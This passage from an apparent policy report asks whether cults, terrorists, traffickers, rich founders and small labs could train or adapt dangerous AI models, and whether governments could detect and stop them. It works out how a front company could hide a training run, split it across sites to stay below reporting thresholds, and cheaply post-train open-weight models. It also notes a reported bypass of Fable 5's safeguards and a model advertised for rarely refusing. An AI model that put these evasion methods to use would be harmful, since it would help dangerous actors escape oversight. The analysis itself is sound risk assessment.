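These lags are suspiciously short, about the same as those of Chinese companies. Like the crossing-time formula, this one assumes that skilled engineers are available. The real lag would be longer, perhaps by years if the cult had to train its own staff. But the table does show that the price of computing would not keep out a cult as rich as Aum.

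Including salaries would not change this estimate much. If hardware made up 47 to 67% of the total cost, as Epoch AI found for other developers, the whole project would cost $310 million to $450 million, or 15 to 21% of Aum's assets.

### Hiring people who do not know whom they work for

A cult that wanted to end the world would struggle to recruit engineers who knew its aim, but it might not need to tell them. Bleek notes that about a dozen members of Aum's inner circle personally carried out its crimes. Other members staffed its weapons plants, probably often without knowing what they were making.

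An AI company would suit this arrangement better than a sarin plant. Training a general-purpose model is legal, and the work looks the same whatever the owner intends. A cult could set up an ordinary-looking start-up, hire 50 engineers for $15 million a year ($300,000 each), and have them build a model for customers. One trusted member with access to the weights could then copy them. Only the few people who adapted the copy for an attack would have to know about the plan.

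Aum's history weakens the claim that a group forced to hide cannot train a dangerous AI model. Aum hid its laboratories, but it was a registered religion with businesses, lawyers and a publishing house, and until 1995 it had much of the freedom of a company.

The start-up would still have trouble hiring engineers who have trained large models, because they can choose among well-known employers and would ask who the investors were and who was leading the research. Aum promoted people for their devotion to Asahara. If it put a loyal member with the wrong expertise in charge, as it did with its biological programme, the engineers might leave or waste the money. Aum could instead recruit experienced engineers to the religion, as it did with doctors and chemists, but finding several with the right skills would take luck or a lot of time.

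### Who would notice the chips

At $2 per chip-hour, $210 million rents about 12,000 H100s for a year. That is nearly 16 times the computing power that US rules treat as significant when a Chinese company rents it. But those rules depend on where the customer is headquartered, so they would not apply to a Japanese start-up. The United States also extended its licence rules for chip sales to five countries in November 2026, but Japan is not one of them.

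American exporters need a licence if they know that a buyer will use a product to make chemical or biological weapons, but Aum's suppliers had no reason to suspect this. The cult was acquiring sensitive technology in the United States, but an American official later told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that "they weren't on our radar screen." A seller that checked its customers against a list of known terrorists before the subway attack would not have found Aum.

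Cloud companies want to be paid, so they have reason to examine a customer who wants 12,000 chips. They would probably ask for a deposit, check the start-up's accounts and assign staff to help it. These checks would expose a fraudster with no money more easily than a rich cult. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with hacking. A year later President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. Even if the rule had taken effect, a front company could have named a member with a clean record as its owner, and a cult based in the United States would have been exempt.

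Aum's record suggests that its front companies could have passed such checks. In 2000, five years after the subway attack, police told Japan's Defense Agency that a software company affiliated with Aum had helped build an army communications network, which was due to start operating the next day. CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies*, a collection of news reports, explains that the agency's contractors had subcontracted part of the work to the Aum company. The police had also linked the company to software for two government ministries. A cloud company could easily miss a link to an unknown cult, since the Defense Agency missed one to the most notorious cult in the country.

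A group would find it harder to escape cloud companies' notice altogether. It could spread its small experiments across many providers, but the chips in a large final run must constantly exchange data, so most of them have to be in one place or closely linked. At 25% utilisation, the $48 million run would occupy about 11,000 chips for three months. A provider would certainly notice such a customer, but it would not know why the customer wanted a model.

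Ordinary police work is more likely to reveal the purpose. By 1994, Aum had murdered a lawyer and his family. Former members and relatives had complained about kidnappings, and a group of lawyers had reported Asahara's sermons on sarin to the police. CNAS calls the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax" but says the few actions the police took severely disrupted its programmes. A police force that investigated the murders properly could also have stopped a secret AI project, without any rule about chips, if it had acted before someone copied the weights.

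### Why train at all

A group that wanted a model's help with an attack would have little reason to do any of this today. Chan points out that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. The group could also download an open-weight model and modify it in private. For $210 million, it could pay for 10,000 rounds of further training at about $20,000 each. In Sytsma's comparison of value and cost, the relevant cost is the price of the cheapest way to get a capability.

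Training from scratch would make sense mainly if developers stopped publishing dangerous models, protected their weights and filtered customers' requests. Even then, a group could start from an older open-weight model and add the missing knowledge, if the material was available. This would save more if the dangerous ability depended mostly on particular facts than if it required a better model overall.

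Aum did not always choose the cheapest option. It had bought rifles from the former Soviet Union, yet it also set up workshops to make 1,000 copies of a Russian automatic rifle, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice. Asahara might have wanted to train his own AI model, even if using a foreign one was cheaper, because he believed that foreign models were part of a conspiracy against him. But he would probably also have ordered the engineers to move on to something else halfway through.

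### Richer groups with less freedom

The Islamic State had a much larger income than Aum. It governed more people than live in New York City and could tax them all. The International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation, a research group in London, estimated in 2017 that the Islamic State took in up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and at most $870 million in 2016. The higher figure would have paid for MiniMax's yearly research compute 13 times over.

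The Islamic State had to spend most of that income on a war and on running cities. An American-led coalition was bombing its territory, so it could not have kept a data centre running there for long. A front company abroad would have been riskier than one run by Aum, because banks and intelligence services in dozens of countries were already looking for the Islamic State's money. The Islamic State's chemical weapons remained crude, despite its income and roughly 40,000 foreign recruits. With AI, it has taken the easier route of using existing models rather than training its own. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram for a study published in July 2026. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of the Islamic State had taught Boko Haram's fighters to use it.

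Drug traffickers have far more money and more practice at hiding it. In 2009 the US Justice Department's National Drug Intelligence Center estimated that Mexican and Colombian trafficking groups made $18 billion to $39 billion a year from wholesale drug sales. No single group received all of that, but a tenth of the lower figure would be $1.8 billion. Traffickers already own legal businesses, bribe officials and pay specialists well, so they could finance an AI start-up more easily than the Islamic State could.

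A trafficker has less reason than Aum to want a model that can help cause a pandemic, because a pandemic would kill his customers and make every government pursue him. He might want help with hacking, fraud or money laundering, but downloaded models already provide some of that. If he did pay for a training run, the main danger to others might be that a disloyal employee would sell the weights to someone with fewer scruples.

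## DeepSeek and xAI: leading labs funded by one rich founder

Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund, founded DeepSeek, and Elon Musk founded xAI. Both companies are non-state actors that have trained models at or near the frontier, and each began as the project of one rich man.

### How a hedge fund became an AI developer

Liang's fund, High-Flyer, started in 2015 and used computer programs to choose its trades. By 2021 it managed 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion. Liang had 100 AI chips in 2015, 1,000 in 2019, and about 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021, according to an interview with him in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023). The A100s were in a cluster called Firefly II, which cost 1 billion yuan (about $155 million). As late as 2023, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such chips.

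Liang told Yu that investing needed only a few chips, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. A business partner later said of his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster, "We didn't take him seriously" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The United States did not restrict such chips until October 2022, so no government was trying to stop him.

In 2023 Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company to build large models. The venture capitalists he approached wanted returns sooner than research could provide, so High-Flyer funded it from its own research budget.

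Firefly II is a real counterpart to the training budget imagined for Aum. It cost less than a tenth of what Aum's assets would have been worth in 2021, and had nearly as many chips as that budget would rent today, though each was about a third as fast as an H100. Liang also had less trouble finding staff than a hidden group might expect. High-Flyer filled its core technical jobs mainly with new graduates and people one or two years out of university, because Liang valued ability over experience. But some of its people had practised on large clusters for years without interruption before DeepSeek existed, whereas Aum dismantled its laboratories whenever it feared a raid.

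### What the $5.6 million for V3 covers

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, with a technical report that put the training cost at about $5.6 million. Many readers took this as the price of building a frontier model. Pan and Cheng (2025) concluded in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that the old assumption that only billion-dollar companies could train such models "simply no longer holds true".

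DeepSeek got the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2. About 96% of those hours went into the main training run, and the rest into teaching the model to handle longer texts and into post-training. The company acknowledged in the same report that the sum left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips, 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Other ways of counting give much larger sums:

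| What is counted | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Chip rental for the final training of V3 | $5.6 million |
| The same, with experiments at MiniMax's rate | $24 million |
| The same, with experiments at OpenAI's rate | $56 million |
| Buying 2,048 chips at $30,000 each | $61 million |
| Building Firefly II in 2021 | $155 million |

The figure is plausible for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb therefore puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/150 of the estimate for Grok 4.

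Pan and Cheng worry that a terrorist could use such a model to help make weapons. That danger comes from DeepSeek's decision to publish the weights, and would be just as great if V3 had cost a billion dollars to train.

DeepSeek's fundraising is good evidence that staying near the frontier costs more than $5.6 million. In June 2026 it closed its first round of outside funding, worth over $7 billion (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). A second round in the autumn brought the total to more than 150 billion yuan (some $22 billion), about 4,000 times the quoted cost of V3. Some of that will pay for serving customers rather than for training. The second round valued the company at $91.7 billion (Yicai Global, 2026, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*), yet the US government put its V4 Pro model about eight months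 behind the American frontier.

The new shareholders include Tencent, the battery maker CATL, and the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom. Liang has kept control. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his stake at about 67%. The newest investors hold their shares through a partnership run by a company that Liang almost wholly owns.

### Musk and the Colossus data centres

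Musk founded xAI in 2023 and raised $6 billion from investors in May 2024. xAI's first large data centre, Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, was running by September with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and had twice as many the following February. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, when the company was two years old.

By then xAI was building a second site nearby. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks the site's growth using satellite and drone images, company disclosures and a model of how much heat the visible cooling equipment can remove. In the table, IT power is the power available to the computers themselves.

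| Date | IT power | H100 equivalents | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 megawatts | 278,000 | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 490 megawatts | 556,000 | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 946 megawatts | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 megawatts | 1,824,000 | $58.0 billion |

San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. In November 2026, only one AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks exceeded that, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic.

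xAI gives even shorter construction times than these dates suggest. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) quotes 122 days for the first Colossus and 91 for the second. But The Decoder reports that xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 on 7 March 2025, and Epoch AI's timeline shows the first chips running about seven months later. The 91 days probably cover only the last part of the work. Seven months is still very fast for a site of that size.

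Musk is the world's first trillionaire, but he has not paid for all this himself. His rocket company SpaceX, which was already earning billions of dollars a year from satellite internet, bought xAI in February 2026 and raised a further $75 billion when it sold shares to the public in June. SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk's SpaceX pops 20%* (2026) notes that Musk still has 82.4% of the votes. The Decoder reports that SpaceX also rents computing power at both Colossus sites to Anthropic, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

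### What separates these firms from a cult with the same money

A site like Colossus 2 cannot be hidden. In January 2026 Musk announced that it had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI's researchers published a satellite image and estimated that the cooling equipment could handle only about 350 megawatts. If a small research institute can check such a claim from public images, an intelligence service certainly can.

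Satellites are much less useful for finding smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) mostly covers sites planned to reach at least 100 megawatts, and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. At Grok 4's power use per chip, the 12,000 H100s that a tenth of Aum's assets could rent would draw about 15 megawatts, and the chips that trained V3 would draw under three. Satellites therefore could not have distinguished DeepSeek in 2024 from a cult, though they can distinguish xAI from one. DeepSeek was visible because it behaved like a company. It registered under its own name, advertised jobs and published its methods, and its founder gave interviews.

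Both firms also depend on outsiders who could refuse to deal with them. xAI buys its chips from Nvidia, and SpaceX has told investors that it cannot get enough chips for its planned data centres in orbit. xAI also relies on gas turbines from Solaris for electricity. According to SemiAnalysis, Solaris was to own just over half of the joint venture supplying most of them. Staff can resign or talk to the press. Investors rarely control such a firm, but selling shares to the public makes it more visible. SpaceX had to disclose details of its data centres in its share prospectus, including the number of processors in each cluster, and Epoch AI used those numbers to check its own.

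A cult's front company would also depend on outsiders, but they would see an ordinary customer, as Nvidia did when High-Flyer ordered 10,000 chips. A firm with a data centre, bank accounts and a founder who wants to stay out of prison will usually obey a government order to stop. But if a government found out what the cult's model was for and gave that order, the few members who knew the plan could copy the weights and disappear.

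### June 2026: the US government stops two models

The United States used this power on Friday 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm. It could comply quickly only by switching both models off for everyone, and it did so that evening.

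The government had apparently learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on procedures for future models. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

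The order also affected OpenAI, which had received no order itself. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, telling customers that the government had asked it to start this way. It released the model fully after officials approved this in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the official "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models is now voluntary in name only.

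The events of June 2026 show fairly clearly that a government can command a leading lab. Anthropic disagreed with the order, had hundreds of millions of users and was preparing to sell shares to the public, yet it complied within hours. But the order covered only access to the models. It did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or stop training new models, and it worked because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, it could not have cut off access to the model.

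The legal basis is also uncertain, because the government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argues that it was probably a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for anything that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used this power over chip sales to China, but never so broadly. Days before the order, a commentator on Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any compulsory licensing of models without a plausible basis in law. That prediction remains largely untested, because Anthropic complied and the order lasted less than three weeks.

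### When the power to stop a lab is not enough

The Chinese government could surely stop DeepSeek from publishing weights, and it has more influence now that state-owned companies are among the shareholders. But Xi Jinping has backed open weights, so for now this power doesn't protect anyone outside China from what DeepSeek publishes.

Governments can also be slow. The US government acted against Fable 5 only after the model was on sale. xAI installed its first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 in seven months, while the US proposal to make cloud companies check their foreign customers never took effect. Local officials may have even less time. When Memphis residents resisted gas turbines, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

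Speed matters most where one person decides what to publish. Liang told Yu in 2023 that DeepSeek would share most of its results, so that a few companies could not monopolise the technology. He owns two thirds of the shares, so he can do this without any investor's agreement. Musk could outvote all other SpaceX shareholders combined. Anyone who wanted to stop either man from publishing a dangerous model would have to act before he ordered its release. American officials might lack the authority to act that early, since Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left them only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

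Concentrated ownership does help governments in one way, because they have to persuade or threaten only one person. Both founders have a great deal to lose. Musk's fortune is mostly in companies that governments can fine, investigate or stop buying from.

A company might instead move to a country that would leave it alone. No leading AI developer appears to have done this, and one that owned a site like Colossus 2 would have to abandon tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment. It would also need new chips, and likely host countries such as the UAE can get those only with American permission. Companies that rent their computing power could leave more easily. An owner who only wanted to publish a finished model's weights could carry them abroad on a few hard drives. Staff can move too. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus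 predicted the June order would send many Chinese-born researchers back to China.

Some critics are more worried that the government will use the power too readily. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military uses of its models, and some observers told Kahn or wrote publicly that the June order looked like punishment. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a competitor of a company his family had invested in. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and court review. Such rules would make misuse harder and probably make companies more willing to comply. But a court hearing takes time, so the rules would have to let officials act first and justify themselves afterwards, at least for a model whose owner was about to publish it.

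### Actors that some government can see and stop

These cases suggest dividing actors by whether some government can both see and stop them, rather than by whether they are states. This means the government knows that an actor is training or holding a capable model, and can give it an order that it will obey or that police can enforce.

| Actor | Can a government see it? | Can that government stop it? |
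|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or xAI | Yes | Yes, until the weights are public |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes, but Beijing may not want to |
| Cult with a front company | It sees the company but not the purpose | Yes, if it learns the purpose in time |
| North Korea | Partly, through satellites and spies | Not without risking a war |
| Person with downloaded weights | Rarely | Only after finding him |

This distinction explains why the strategists worry less about Anthropic's training capacity than they would about a terrorist group's, though neither is a state. It also groups North Korea with terrorists. The United States and China fit less clearly into either group, because no other government can give them orders. Their rivals can see their largest projects but have to rely on threats.

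The line also shows whom a policy would affect. Pan and Cheng propose a global tax on AI developers, with higher rates for products that add more to the risk of chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. DeepSeek and xAI would have to pay it, or at least could not avoid it for long. The tax would affect someone who modified an old model at home only by making developers more careful about what they published.

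Training a model of any given ability keeps needing less computing power, so an actor can fall below the size that is usually tracked without changing its behaviour. Suppose that some ability now takes the whole of Colossus 2 to train, and that better software cuts the compute needed tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's central guess. In a year, a 95-megawatt site would be enough, just below the size at which Epoch AI usually starts tracking. This would take seven months at fiftyfold a year, the top of Ho's range, and a little over three years at twofold, the bottom. After that, governments would have to find developers through chip orders, cloud contracts, company records and informers. These sources can reveal much smaller projects but provide less information about what the model is for.

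## Small teams, volunteer networks and biology models

Many AI developers are far too small for satellites to find. Since 2025, several organisations much smaller than DeepSeek have trained large language models from scratch on clusters that draw only a few megawatts.

### Three models trained from scratch

Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained a model called Trinity Large. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, trained Olmo 3. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University and now belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena, trained Marin 535B.

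| Model | Training compute | Chips | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,024 H100s | 56 days | $2.75 million (chip rental) |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,048 B300s | 33 days | $20 million |
| Marin 535B | 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 792 GB200s | Under three months | Donated chips |

The first two compute figures come from the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. The third is the planned total reported in Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Each run took less than 1/180 of Grok 4's compute, and less than DeepSeek used for V3.

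*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, counts only chip-hours in its cost for Olmo, at $2 each. Ai2's own paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), reports elapsed time instead of a price, because a price for chip-hours leaves out much of the work, such as the repeated experiments that post-training requires. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued its best post-training run for another 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1, which would add about $230,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

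The $20 million Arcee spent was about half of the venture capital it had raised, according to The Decoder. Its final training run took 1.6 million chip-hours. Even at $5 an hour for these newer chips, that would be only $8 million, so the total presumably includes salaries, data and smaller models. At Grok 4's price per operation, $20 million would buy 15 times as much compute as Trinity Large used. Estimates based only on the price of compute therefore considerably overstate what a group with that budget could do.

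Arcee admits, in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, that it was new to training at this scale, and it bought much of the expertise from other companies. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 people from Arcee and seven from Prime Intellect, which managed the chips. A third company, DatologyAI, prepared the training data and generated more than eight trillion tokens of it. The first attempts at Trinity Large were unstable, and the team had to change how the model divides work among its parts. The chips were also so new that they failed intermittently until the engineers installed updated firmware. A small team can evidently solve such problems if it can hire specialists, openly or through a front company.

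Marin had even fewer people. Its full-time staff grew from one to ten in a year, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin planned to finish the main training run on 1 December, but Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) records that it finished on 5 November.

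Before the final run, Marin trained a series of small models to predict how the large one would turn out. Huxiu reports that these used only about 1% as much compute as the final run. MiniMax, by contrast, spent more than three times as much on its other research computing as on final runs. The 1% excludes the earlier models on which Marin's staff gained their experience, but another team could skip some of that work too, because Marin publishes its code, data recipes and failed experiments as it goes. This could reduce a hidden group's need for skilled staff, though someone would still have to keep the chips running.

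These teams are well behind the leaders. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Snowball, a 67-billion-weight model that Marin released in October, nine to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so Snowball is probably more than a year behind the frontier. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* reports that an early version of Trinity Large scored 63% on a graduate-level science test. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 72% on the same test a year before. The early version of Trinity Large had received only brief post-training, so the comparison is a little unfair to Arcee.

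Lack of compute doesn't fully explain the lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about one and a half times as much compute to train as Marin 535B, and it nearly matched Grok 4. Feuer blames post-training for much of the difficulty. Free software for reinforcement learning is immature, and very little good reinforcement learning data is public. Other new labs buy such data from brokers and hire large engineering teams to write their own software.

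### Training over the internet

A group that cannot get a thousand chips in one place might combine chips in many places. This is hard because, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, the chips in an ordinary training run exchange updates several times a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary training of a model the size of DeepSeek V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years.

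The main solution is to communicate less often and send less each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a 72-billion-weight model that participants around the world trained in rounds:

1. Each participant starts from the same copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data for 20 minutes.
2. The participant's software works out how the weights have changed. It keeps the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounds them, and saves the rest for later rounds. This shrinks the file more than 146-fold.
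3. A program called a validator checks on a small sample of data whether each participant's changes improve the model. It rejects poor or copied work.
4. Everyone downloads the accepted changes, averages them and applies them to the model.

The exchange takes about 70 seconds, so the chips spend 94.5% of their time computing. Anyone could join, but Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight B200 chips, which would cost $240,000 at $30,000 each. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 per round. The network was therefore more like a small data centre spread across different locations than a group of hobbyists.

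Pluralis Research can use cheaper hardware than Covenant because it divides its model into seven stages and gives each participant only one. Each Covenant participant needs enough memory to train the whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-weight model this way in 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a central cluster of H100s would have.

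| Model | Organisation | Training compute | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 8,300 times as much |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,050 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 19,000 times as much |

Covenant-72B appeared in March 2026 and performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta had released more than two and a half years earlier, in July 2023. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24% on a general-knowledge test with four answers per question, which is no better than guessing. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* treats the Consilience run as proof that the method works and announces a move to more useful models.

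Quality also suffers as more participants join, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight did as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If this pattern continued, a run with *n* participants would need more compute than a central run by a factor of:

1.5^(log₈ *n*)

For 10,000 participants, the factor is about six. That is substantial, but a network could make up for it by training longer. Better compression could also allow much larger models than today's, so Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to be the main limit.

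The harder problem is finding enough chips. From 2020 to 2025, the largest training runs over the internet grew about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, and uses two earlier networks to gauge how large such a project could get. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The equipment that runs Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and AI chips bought for the same amount could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and a training network would need a comparable way to make money.

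Growth seems to have slowed in 2026. If it had continued at 20-fold a year, a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have followed Consilience by now. Covenant-72B, apparently the largest completed run, used less than a tenth of that. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much larger successor.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that regulators can rely on large data centres being easy to detect, but training over the internet could weaken that advantage. A public volunteer network would still be a poor place for a terrorist group to hide, since strangers can follow the run and leave if they dislike its purpose. Companies also control parts of these networks. Covenant's participants exchange their files through Cloudflare, an American internet company, and Pluralis decides which machines may join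 its run. Pluralis participants don't get a copy of the finished model, because each machine holds only part of it.

A bigger concern is that one customer could use the same methods privately to link chips rented from many companies. A cult as rich as Aum could spend a tenth of its assets on computing and afford a final run that needed 11,000 H100s for three months. That many chips would attract attention in one place, but if they were spread over 15 sites, each would have fewer than 760, below the level that US rules treat as significant for Chinese customers. By the formula above, splitting the run this way would require 1.7 times as much compute, so it would take about five months. The run would also be about 40 times larger than Covenant-72B, and the cult's engineers would have to make it work without outside help. The approach is more realistic for a Chinese company with experienced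 engineers, and its legality would depend on whether regulators consider sites "linked" when they exchange data only every 20 minutes.

### Post-training a downloaded model

Reinforcement learning is better suited to scattered computers. Most of the work is having the model attempt tasks, and each computer can do this separately and send back only the text of its attempts. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, to improve an existing open-weight model, QwQ-32B.

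The company's next model, INTELLECT-3, is a good example of the middle route between training a model from scratch and obtaining a finished one. Prime Intellect started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-weight base model that Z.ai had published, and post-trained it on a single cluster of 512 H200s rather than over the internet (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*, 2025).

They first trained the model on worked examples, many written by DeepSeek-R1, and then used reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems in mathematics, science, programming and logic. The model tried each problem 16 times, software checked the answers, and training made the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. Three quarters of the machines in this stage generated attempts, and the rest updated the weights.

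Z.ai had also post-trained the same base model, so the two models can be compared directly. INTELLECT-3 scored higher on all six tests that Senghaas and colleagues report. The gains were six to eight points in competition mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but only about one point on two tests of difficult scientific and academic questions. Z.ai's newer and larger GLM-4.6 still beat INTELLECT-3 on five of the six. Post-training can improve a base model's performance a good deal, but a better base model is still an advantage.

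The work took two months, including failed experiments. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $1.5 million, plus salaries for a team that lists 22 authors. Some projects cost less. *Buy versus Build an LLM* records that MiniMax spent $530,000 on chips for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model.

A developer can also add knowledge that the original model lacks. Singapore's SEA-LION project trained Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama model on 200 billion more tokens, along with millions of example conversations in Southeast Asian languages. The chip-hours listed for this would cost about $150,000 at the same price. Other developers change how a model behaves. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* advertises that its 36-billion-weight model leads all popular models on RefusalBench, which tests how often a model helps with requests that other models tend to refuse.

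AI agents are beginning to do some of the engineers' work. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent running on the open-weight GLM-5.2 post-trained a base model by itself and raised that model's overall score on a set of tests from 4.6% to 33.1%. The base model had only three billion weights, and training on large clusters brings problems that an experiment this small doesn't cover. But a group could run this agent privately, so it would not have to recruit as many engineers or reveal its work by using a rented model.

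INTELLECT-3 partly supports the strategists' claim that non-state actors depend on what others lose or release. Prime Intellect needed Z.ai's base model and DeepSeek's worked examples, and the project would have been much more expensive without them. But the finished model could do things that neither company's release could at that size. A developer that wants to keep a dangerous skill from the public therefore has to consider what others could add to its model for a million dollars, as well as what the model can do at release. The gains in hacking made by Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came entirely from post-training, which suggests that others could add a lot.

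Post-training works best for skills that software can check automatically. A computer can tell whether a program runs or an attack on a test network succeeds, so a model can practise these tasks thousands of times without a human. Software cannot check a laboratory procedure in the same way, so post-training is a more immediate worry for hacking than for biological weapons.

### Biology models

Genomic language models learn from DNA instead of text. DNA is a long sequence of four chemical letters, and the models learn to predict the next letter much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. Researchers use these models to estimate which mutations are harmful and to propose new sequences for study. One of the largest is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, developed with Nvidia and several universities.

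The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights, and its data set contains 8.8 trillion tokens, according to *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025). If the model read each token once, training took:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (8.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training the largest Evo 2 took about 1/240 of Grok 4's compute, which would cost some $2 million at Grok 4's price per operation. Narrower models need far less. Open Athena describes MarinDNA, a one-billion-weight model, as competitive with the largest Evo 2 after about 1/1,980 of the training compute. That would be around 10²¹ FLOP, or $1,000 at the same price. The claim is probably about judging the effects of mutations, since Open Athena also compares the two models' speed at that task. MarinDNA may not match Evo 2 on other tasks.

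Chip controls could not prevent a $1,000 training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tried to account for small biology models by requiring developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Evo 2 would have exceeded that threshold, but MarinDNA's training compute was only a hundredth of it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

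Evo 2's developers published its weights, but as a precaution they had left out of its training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested this precaution and concluded that leaving data out is not a reliable safeguard on its own, because others can restore some of the missing ability once the weights are public. This makes it look less promising to remove dangerous biology from the training data of general language models, as Moonshot did with hacking material. It could still be worth doing as one obstacle among several.

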